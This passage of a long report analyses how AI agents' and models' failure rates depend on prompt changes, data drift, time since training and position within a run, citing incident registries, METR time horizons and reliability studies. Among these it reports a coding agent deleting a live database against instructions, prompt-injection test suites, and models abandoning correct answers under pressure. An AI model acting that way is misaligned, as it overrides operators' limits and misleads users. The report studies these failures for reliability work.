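| **Failures per 1,000 requests** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** | |

The 180 failures show a constant rate when measured by time since the last change. The agent did not get worse while any one prompt was in use, and each rise came with a new prompt. The model seems to be wearing out only when the same failures are measured by time since training, because the rate then triples. Replacing the model because of its age could leave the cause in place. The shop should first run prompt 1 on recent requests. If the failure rate drops back to 1 per 1,000, the newer prompts are at fault. If it stays at 3 per 1,000, the requests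 or something else probably changed at about the same time as the prompts.

Conversely, a peak on the change clock can disappear on the training clock, as with the bomber repairs that rose after each inspection. An analyst should therefore record the dates needed for every clock and compare the clocks before deciding that a system is aging.

Even on a single clock, the failure rate depends on the unit of exposure. If the refund agent's traffic doubles and its failures per 1,000 requests stay the same, its failures per week will double.

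### What public incident databases can support

Public collections of AI incidents do not contain failure rates, so an operator without its own records cannot get them there. Aviation companies in the United States have to report accidents, but the AI Incident Database relies on cases that attracted enough attention to appear in the popular or research press. Its editors call these "public incidents" and say that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from them.

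*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a failure and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's scope. If half of all cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would reach the database. If the pass rate at one filter rose from 50% to 60%, the number of entries would grow by a fifth even if the number of failures stayed the same.

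The filters also favor some kinds of failure over others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that reliance on media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, sudden and alarming events are more likely to appear than harms that build slowly, such as emotional dependence.

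A rising incident count is therefore hard to interpret. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that the AI Incident Database had recorded more incidents in the ten months to October 2025 than in all of 2024. AI use also grew over this period, so the count alone cannot show whether each use became riskier. Dividing incidents by a measure of use does not solve the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attempts this but warns that public attention can increase reporting as use grows, and that coverage may later fall as AI becomes routine.

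In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to infer which phase of a six-phase incident cycle self-driving cars were in, then checked the result directly against data from California's mandatory reports. Agreement was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Even mandatory reports can lack exposure data. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes but not miles driven. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them.

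Incident collections are more useful for finding out how systems fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 public records of AI agent failures and vulnerabilities. In 92 of them, the system failed without an attacker. In one such case, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to make changes. The researchers also found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent test suite depended on an attacker's hidden instructions. A shop that used only this suite would not test whether its agent pays twice after an ordinary timeout.

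Of the registry's 336 cases in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm. That figure depends heavily on who publishes reports, since many entries are researchers' demonstrations of possible attacks. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that a deployed agent will cause harm, and Kumar and colleagues say that the registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates or rank vendors.

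### What a usable log must record

The operator is usually best placed to collect the missing exposure data. Its log has to cover successful requests as well as failures, because a file of failures alone has the same defect as a public incident database. For the refund agent, each request needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What the shop records | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact model version and date of its last change | Separates failures before and after an update |
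| Prompt | Prompt version and any saved memory the agent used | Shows whether instructions or memory changed |
| Tools | Tool versions, calls, results and permissions | Reveals timeouts, repeated payments and actions beyond the agent's authority |
| Exposure | Start and end times, request type, number of tool calls | Supplies the denominator and position within the run |
| Outcome and severity | Decision, later correction, clerk intervention, failure level and severity class | Keeps minor errors apart from serious ones |
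| Repair | What the shop changed, when, and which failure prompted it | Allows a comparison before and after the repair |

Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model, revising a policy or tightening a permission as a repair whose effect the operator can measure. Suppose the agent made 30 double payments in 60,000 requests before the shop added unique payment references, and 6 in 40,000 afterward. The rate fell from 0.50 to 0.15 per 1,000 requests. The raw counts exaggerate the improvement because the second period had fewer requests. The shop should also check whether the mix of requests changed and whether clerks audited both periods equally closely.

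The log should include near misses, such as a wrong payment that a clerk blocks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends recording failures caught before execution, so that an analyst can measure how often a system errs separately from how often its errors cause harm. If the shop recorded only completed payments, a more attentive clerk would make the agent look more reliable.

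Detailed logs can expose customers' private information. The shop can restrict access to names and messages while keeping order references, tool calls and version numbers, but the logs must contain enough detail to reconstruct a failure. Privacy and commercial secrecy also limit what outsiders can learn. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but outside researchers cannot analyze incidents that are kept private. Pan and colleagues found no public repository that links agents' failures in the field to exposure, versions and repairs, so for now an operator can seldom use a failure rate measured on another deployment.

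## Whether models get worse with time since training

Many AI models become less accurate after training even though their weights stay the same. If accuracy usually began to fall at a certain age, an operator could retrain or replace each model shortly before then, as airlines do with parts that wear out.

### How a frozen model loses accuracy

A model's accuracy is an average over the inputs it receives, so it can change when those inputs change. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, distinguish feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

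Suppose the online shop trains a small model on past decisions to predict which refund requests are eligible. The model is right on 95% of clothing requests and 80% of electronics requests. If electronics grow from 10% to 40% of requests, this feature drift lowers the model's overall accuracy from 93.5% to 89%, although it handles each kind of request as well as before. Concept drift occurs if the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30. A request made on day 45 looks the same as before, but the correct answer has changed from yes to no.

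Concept drift usually lowers accuracy, but feature drift may be harmless. Leest and colleagues imagine a website whose younger users suddenly visit less often. The website's model would need retraining if a competitor's sale had changed how younger users behave, but not if a marketing campaign for older shoppers had temporarily changed the mix of visitors or a fault had corrupted the data.

The idea that unchanged software can age is older than modern AI. In *Software Aging* (1994), the software engineer David Parnas argues that software declines when its owners fail to adapt it to changing needs, and also when they modify it without understanding its design. He therefore calls the objection that a program is a mathematical object, and mathematics does not decay, "true but not really relevant". He says a program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find the computer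 it ran on, but nobody would use it.

Both of Parnas's causes are events, and time matters because more of them happen in ten years than in one. He considers aging inevitable, but he argues from experience and gives no failure rates by age. His essay therefore does not show that an old program is more likely to fail next month than a newer one.

### What the widely quoted 91% counts

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure AI aging directly. They used 32 datasets from four industries: flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and two weather measures in Basel. On each dataset they tested four standard types of model, none of them a language model: a penalized linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

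They defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained on then-current data. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then compared its errors:

relative error = mean squared error at that age ÷ mean squared error at training

Vela and colleagues found that models degraded with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model type. Their paper gives no numerical threshold for degradation, so the 91% may include small losses as well as large ones. It also does not estimate how many deployed tools will degrade, as the review *High Time for Pathology AI* points out for pathology. The team deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, so the results provide little evidence about how models perform after such changes.

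They found several patterns, which differ in whether they would justify retraining at a fixed age:

| Pattern | Would a fixed retraining age help? |
|---|---|
| Little change for years | No |
| Gradual decline | Yes, if most models reach the operator's error limit at about the same age |
| Sudden collapse after a long good period | Yes, if the collapse comes at about the same age whenever training took place |
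| Growing gap between the best and worst cases | Only partly; many models would still be accurate at that age, so checking each one is better |
| Errors that rise and fall with the seasons | No; in one case, training on a full year instead of three months reduced the swings |

A chart that combines models trained on different dates can also make a constant hazard look like aging. Suppose a model of any age has a 5% chance each month of encountering a lasting change in the data that doubles its error. Such a change will have affected 26% of models after six months, 46% after a year and 71% after two years, so the average error climbs steadily with age. The median error stays flat until month 14, when the share of affected models passes one half, and then doubles at once. An engineer could mistake that jump for a definite age at which models fail.

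This effect is less likely to explain the results of Vela and colleagues, because they chose smooth data. They found that a neural network for weather became much worse after about a year, while a linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. Some models may therefore really have a typical age at which they become much worse, but an operator would have to establish it for each model and task.

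### Clinical models followed for years

Hospital and health survey records are dated, so researchers can test an old model on later patients. They often report the AUC, which is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a random person who has the outcome than for a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Test data | AUC |
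|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent suicide attempts | 2015 | 2017–2023 | 0.859 in 2015, then 0.852–0.860 |
| Severe tooth loss | 2016 | 2018–2024 | 0.864 in 2016, 0.850 in 2024 |
| Admission from an emergency department | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023 | 0.860 in training, then 0.875 on average |
| Death in intensive care | One year at a time, 2008–2017 | 2018 | 0.852 with 2008 data, 0.881 with 2013, 0.878 with 2017 |
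| Suicide attempts by mental health patients | All years up to 2015 or up to 2019 | 2020 | 0.824 with data to 2015, 0.888 with data to 2019 |

The adolescent score in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* is a clear example of a model that did not get worse with time. It predicted 21% too many attempts in 2017, 2% too few in 2021 and 11% too many in 2023, with no trend in its errors. The Hong Kong models in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* generally did better with newer training data, but the best one was trained on five-year-old data.

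A model can keep ranking people well while its predicted totals drift. The AUC of the tooth-loss model in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* fell by only 0.014 in eight years, but by 2024 the model predicted 27% more cases than occurred.

The same happened with the emergency department model in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, and tested on 455,496 later ones. Its average error in predicting daily bed needs rose from 0.04 beds in training to 7.4. The model had become much worse for planning beds, but not for ranking patients by risk.

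The largest decline in the table comes from Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, who used records from a group of Massachusetts hospitals. They measured how much of its advantage over chance an old model loses, compared with a model trained in the year of the test:

loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) ÷ (AUC of new model − 0.5)

A regression model trained on all earlier years lost 5.1% in accuracy after two years and 12.1% after eight. The decline slowed with age, from about 2.6 percentage points a year in the first two years to 1.2 points a year afterward. Models trained on a single year of data lost more than 17% after eight years. A hospital could use these figures to choose a retraining age by weighing lost accuracy against the cost of retraining, but they show no age at which the decline speeds up.

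By contrast, models that predicted hospital deaths in 1.83 million Maryland hospital records remained effective for more than a year and then declined gradually, according to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025). Across clinical models, the change after eight years ranged from no measurable loss of ranking ability to a loss of more than 17%. That range is too wide to support one retraining age for all of them.

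### Language models and newer facts

A language model cannot have learned facts that appeared after its training data ended. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about financial facts, with 200 four-option questions for each month. Nine of the ten models did significantly worse on facts from later months. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 37% on facts from January 2025 and 27% on those from February, when guessing would score 25%. Four older models scored close to 25% on average, and their scores fell less than the newer models' scores, so harder questions in later months do not explain the drop.

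This drop depends on the date of the fact, not the age of the model. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, the model already lacked about eight months of facts. A year later, it would answer a question about 2024 just as well. Its failure rate rises only if a larger share of requests depends on newer facts.

An operator can often supply the missing facts without replacing the model. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested coding models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Accuracy stayed nearly flat across versions for functions that had never changed, but fell toward the newest versions for functions that had changed. Even the strongest models were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the changed functions. Adding the correct documentation to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, while naming the required version made no measurable difference.

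Some of what looks like aging is already present when a model is released. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy declined roughly linearly as medical guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. This is probably because older guidelines appear more often in training data. A model with this weakness is less accurate on recent guidelines from the day it is released, and a successor trained the same way would have a similar gap.

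The wording of a test also affects the measured decline. *Test of Time* (2025) used another model to reword questions about dated events while keeping the answers the same. With the new wording, the drop after the end of training shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points for GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4's 1.0-point drop became a 2.8-point gain. A small decline on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has become outdated.

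### Slow decay and sudden shocks

The Perth model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022, and its worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. The model was about four years old by then, but even a model trained a month before the wave would have had no data from one like it. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the similar example of a fraud detector that performs poorly after a pandemic changes how people shop.

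A shock happens on a particular date and can hit every model in service that day, whatever its age. It causes sudden failures at no predictable age, so an age limit cannot be set to retire models just before they fail.

A new coding system is another kind of shock. Hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes around 2015. In the Massachusetts data, one method had an AUC of 0.850 on patients from 2020 when its training data ran to 2016, but 0.833 when the data ended in 2015. The AUC of the method that Xiong and colleagues designed to withstand drift fell only from 0.869 to 0.863. These drops are small, so the coding change explains only part of the long-term decline.

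A change to the imaging system can even improve a model's results. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* compared breast cancer models on ultrasound images from before and after a software update. Two models did better on the new images and one did worse. Operators usually know the date of a software update or coding change in advance, so they can prepare for it regardless of the model's age.

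### Scheduled and triggered retraining compared

Direct comparisons only partly support the expectation that, if sudden changes cause much of the loss, retraining when the data change is better than retraining on a schedule.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 runs. In the simulated runs, each model processed 10,000 examples, and the rule that determined the correct answers began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

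| Retraining policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors exceed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best under sudden and gradual change because the error limit often reacted to noise and used up the retrainings before the change came, while the statistical test missed most gradual changes. Under repeated switching, these triggers did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one of network intrusions and one of loan defaults.

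Dasari's design favored the schedule, which always had about half its retrainings left when the change arrived. It also favored the triggers by giving them the correct answers at once, whereas delays would make them slower in practice. Dasari tested only simple linear models. When these models learned from every new example between retrainings, no retraining policy did better than never retraining by a practically significant margin.

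Retraining triggered by detected drift did better at the bank ING. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) forecast processor and memory use on eight machines, using 16 data series that covered about nine months. Models that were never retrained showed no general decline, although memory forecasts gradually worsened on five machines. Retraining after drift was detected required 50% to 67% fewer retrainings than monthly retraining, and its forecast errors were lower on seven series, equal on one and higher on eight.

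Most of these differences were small, but on one machine the error for memory use was 19% higher. That machine's data changed in short bursts, and the drift detector stayed inactive for a while after each alarm. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest retraining models for such machines on a schedule and retraining other models when their data drift.

Two other comparisons are more favorable to triggers. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining after detected drift was about as accurate as retraining at every interval. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a policy that learned when to retrain beat a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings. More frequent retraining does not always help. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between retraining every three months, with an average error of 4.5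 beds a day, and every six months, with an average error of 4.0.

A schedule can be useful even if the hazard is constant, because it limits how long an unnoticed failure lasts. Take again a 5% monthly chance of a lasting change, and suppose that nobody notices the change but retraining corrects its effects. A model retrained once a year spends about 25% of its time in the failed state, and one retrained every three months about 7%. If monitoring reliably reveals the change within a week, scheduled retraining adds little. The right interval therefore depends on how quickly the operator would otherwise notice a failure. It also depends on the costs of retraining and of mistakes, which *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs against each other.

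### Estimating the curve from an operator's own records

An operator with many similar models can estimate how their hazard varies with age. Suppose a retailer runs 50 sales-forecasting models and counts a model as failed when its error first exceeds an agreed limit. Within two years of training, 20 models fail, the retailer withdraws another 14 for unrelated reasons, such as closing a store, and the remaining 16 are still working.

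The retailer divides the two years into six-month intervals, then divides the failures in each interval by the total time that models were in use:

| Age in months | Models at start | Failures | Withdrawn at end | Model-months in use | Failures per 100 model-months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 50 | 6 | 4 | 280 | 2.1 | 0.8–4.7 |
| 6–12 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 225 | 2.2 | 0.7–5.2 |
| 12–18 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 165 | 3.0 | 1.0–7.1 |
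| 18–24 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 108 | 3.7 | 1.0–9.5 |

A model withdrawn at 12 months adds 12 model-months of exposure and is then no longer counted. The number of failures falls from six to four, but the failure rate rises by about 70% because fewer models remain. The ranges for the two rates overlap almost completely, so the rise is only weak evidence of wear-out.

A Weibull fit uses the exact ages. The failures came at 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 20, 22 and 23 months. The hazard at age t is:

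hazard = (β/η) × (t/η)^(β − 1)

Statistical software finds the values of β and η that make the records most probable. For a model that failed, it multiplies the probability of surviving to the age of failure by the hazard at that age. For a model that was withdrawn or is still working, it uses only the probability of surviving to its last recorded age.

The best estimate of the shape β is 1.17, which means a slowly rising hazard, but the 95% range runs from 0.79 to 1.74. Between 3 and 21 months of age, the hazard would fall by about a third at the low end of that range and more than quadruple at the high end. Twenty failures are therefore too few to show whether these models have early-life failures, a constant hazard or wear-out. If the estimate stayed at 1.17, the retailer would need about 120 failures before the range excluded 1.

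Leaving out the 30 models that did not fail would wrongly raise the estimate of β to 1.50, with a range of 1.03 to 2.17, and the retailer might set an age limit without good evidence. The estimate would also be wrong if the retailer tended to withdraw models that were about to fail, because the records would miss some failures.

The calculation assumes that models fail independently. If failures cluster, as they did in some of the self-driving tests, the true uncertainty is even wider, so the retailer should check for clusters, such as five failures in one unusual holiday week, before fitting a curve.

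## How the risk of failure changes during an agent's run

An agent can also fail more often as a single task goes on. The refund agent might handle its second tool call well and its fortieth badly, even though nobody has changed its model, prompt or tools. If so, restarting runs at a set length could prevent failures, much as replacing a part at a set age can when the part wears out.

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*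 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results resembled radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Success then falls by half with each further stretch of equal length. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

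success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 50% of 27-hour tasks, 25% of 54-hour tasks and 12.5% of 81-hour tasks. To find the horizon for another success rate p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success, the multiplier is 0.322, which gives a horizon of 8.7 hours. The horizon is 4.1 hours for 90% success, about 23 minutes for 99%, and a little over two minutes for 99.9%. At high success rates, each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

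Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length therefore squares the chance of success. This would also suggest that agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes. If the model is right, restarting an agent halfway through a task gains nothing, for the same reason that there is no gain in replacing a part whose risk of failure does not change with age.

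METR's 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard predicts. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but it was roughly a fifth across the models tested in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies 19 minutes at 80%, but METR put it at 15. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies 44 minutes at 80%, but METR's figure was 25, as quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure partly reflects the shape of curve it chose.

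A Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall, fits the same data with a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model, meaning that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The shape parameter was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people, whose success drops off more slowly on long tasks. METR's own log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull.

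The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. All the curves in the table are based on the same 27-hour horizon. The log-logistic curve also rests on the assumption that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull with shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

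The 80% horizons differ by a factor of two and the 99% horizons by a factor of seventeen. In the fits Ord discusses, the log-logistic and Weibull 99% horizons differed by a factor of twenty. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An operator who needs 99% success therefore has to test the agent on the operator's own work. About 300 runs without a failure would support a claim of 99% success on the kinds of task tested.

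### Why the hazard can seem to fall

Time in these curves means how long a skilled person would take, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR times experienced professionals who are new to the task, so someone who already knows the code might finish a 27-hour task sooner.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical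 difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but the hazard is 0.05 per hour on half of them and 1 per hour on the rest. Its average success rates would be:

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Constant-hazard prediction from the 2-hour average |
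|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 90% | 14% | 52% | 52% |
| 4 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | 7% |

The agent's hazard is constant on each task, but the average falls much more slowly than a single constant hazard predicts. An analyst who saw only that column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as a task goes on. The decline slows because the hard tasks drop out of the successes, as the bad units drop out of a fleet of mixed quality. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

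Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that measuring the curve more precisely cannot solve the problem. A log-logistic or Weibull curve that seems to show a falling hazard is equally compatible with tasks on which the hazard rises. Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. In the example above, the chance that two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed is 42%, which is also the chance that one run of a four-hour task succeeds. These chances match for any mixture of difficulties if the hazard is constant on each task and the mixture is the same at every task length.

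If the hazard rises during a task, the third and fourth hours are riskier than the first two. One four-hour run is then less likely to succeed than two separate two-hour runs are to both succeed, and a single run with the same chance of success as the pair would be shorter than four hours. If the hazard falls, that single run would be longer than four hours.

Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the most capable models, the median estimate of the matching length was 1.3 times the original in the older release and 1.4 times in the newer one, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao also compared only runs launched at different times, to reduce the chance that a shared fault affected both. In that comparison, the 95% range excluded a constant hazard for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the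 five models that had enough data in the newer one.

These counts overstate the evidence for a rising hazard. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer release that people had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising hazard. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones. If difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs, a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one, and the result looks like a rising hazard even though nothing about the agent changes during the run.

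Finding out how the hazard, the risk of failure at each step, changes during a run requires testing the same task at several lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) partly does this with families of tasks that need more and more steps, and describes performance as falling sharply as the number of steps grows. But performance can fall sharply even if the hazard is constant. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60% of ten-step tasks and only 8% of fifty-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard accelerates over an agent's steps, with success collapsing in as few as sixteen steps when the agent directs itself. It advises operators to expect less success than a constant failure rate per step would imply.

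### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show whether an operator can depend on an agent. A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and always fails the rest. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

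Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. The table compares them for five runs, assuming that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of success on the tasks with mixed results.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Pattern like GPT-5's | 50% | 66% | 34% |
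| 90% chance on every task | 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

One success in several runs is enough only if somebody can recognize the good run, for example by testing five versions of a program and keeping one that works. The refund agent can't be rerun this way, because each run may pay out money. A shop that uses an agent for a nightly job needs every run to succeed, and an agent with a 99% chance of success each night has only a 74% chance of completing thirty nights without a failure.

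Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four runs was about 2.3 times shorter than for one run. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon for one run would fall to about 12 hours for four.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether newer models have become more dependable as well as more accurate. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had survived an earlier check for errors. They measured four dimensions of reliability:

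- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Each agent attempted every task five times.
- **Robustness** is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tool faults, which the researchers injected with a probability of 20%.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
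- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules and how much harm the violations cause.

For each task, the consistency score for results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

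Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Newer models did estimate their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is also the main risk for the refund agent.

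These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. They concern variation between runs and do not show whether the hazard rises during a run. But they mean that one successful test of a long task is poor evidence that the agent will complete the same task again.

### How models give way in a conversation

In a conversation, each turn is a new chance to fail, so researchers can observe the hazard directly. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) put 700 questions from 39 academic subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When a model answered correctly, they sent up to eight follow-ups designed to make it change its answer. Some were misleading or rude, while others appealed to emotion, expert opinion or consensus. They counted a conversation as failed at the first wrong answer. The data covered 36,951 turns.

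They then estimated how the hazard in each round depended on the model, subject, difficulty, prompt length and three measures of how the conversation's meaning shifted: the change from one prompt to the next, the distance between a new prompt and everything before it, and the total change so far. A one-unit increase in the first measure multiplied GPT-4o's hazard by about 4.7. This hazard ratio is an average, because the effect varied between rounds.

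A larger total change so far in a conversation appeared to protect the models from failure. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that models adapt to gradual drift, but at least part of the effect has a simpler explanation. The total can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that survive eight rounds will tend to have a larger total than those that fail in the second. The paper also describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most total change, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

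They also built a monitor that raises an alert when the estimated chance of failure in the next two rounds passes a threshold. They tried it on 140 conversations that they had kept out of the analysis:

| | Warned before failure (88 failing conversations) | False alarm (52 that did not fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival-based monitor | 76% | 19% |
| Simple limit on change in meaning | 62% | 32% |

The median warning came two turns before the wrong answer. This is a P–F interval of two turns in RCM terms, so a check every five turns would miss many of the warnings. The monitor analysed past conversations, and nobody tested whether acting on an alert would have prevented the failure. More than 60% of the test conversations failed under deliberate pressure, so a much larger share of the monitor's alerts would probably be false in ordinary use.

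The models in this study are old and the follow-ups were attacks, so it provides little evidence about how fast a current agent deteriorates in normal work. But it shows that what a user sends can matter more than the number of turns. Ending every conversation after six turns would cut off many that were going well and would not prevent a failure in the third turn.

### What can age within a run

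Three changes within a run could make an agent more likely to fail as it continues.

One reason the risk of failure may change during a run is that the context, the text the model reads before each action, grows. It contains the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. As a run continues, dozens of order records may follow the returns policy that a refund agent read at the start. When the context reaches its maximum size, the program that runs the agent has to cut or summarize older text, which can remove a rule or a customer's request. Li, Krishnan and Padman cite earlier experiments in which models had difficulty using information from distant parts of a conversation.

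Saved memory can also go out of date. Suppose the refund agent notes on Monday that a parcel has not arrived, and the customer receives it before contacting the agent again on Thursday. The note is now false, and the risk of relying on it depends on its age, however short the new conversation is. The shop can make such notes expire after a day or have the agent check the order again before it issues a refund.

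Finally, errors can accumulate. If the agent misreads an order number in its third step, every later step may use the wrong order. The failure may not be visible until step 40, so counting failures by the step where somebody noticed them would exaggerate the risk late in a run. In other experiments that Li, Krishnan and Padman cite, models did worse over several turns than in one, partly because they drew conclusions too early and then relied on their own wrong answers.

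To separate the effects of length and earlier errors, the shop can give the agent the same refund request in three settings: in a fresh context, after forty correct tool calls for other requests, and after the same forty calls with one mistake among them. If the second setting produces more failures than the first, length is a problem. If only the third does, the shop should concentrate on catching mistakes early. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 4% one would take about 1,100 runs in each setting.

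### When to restart a run

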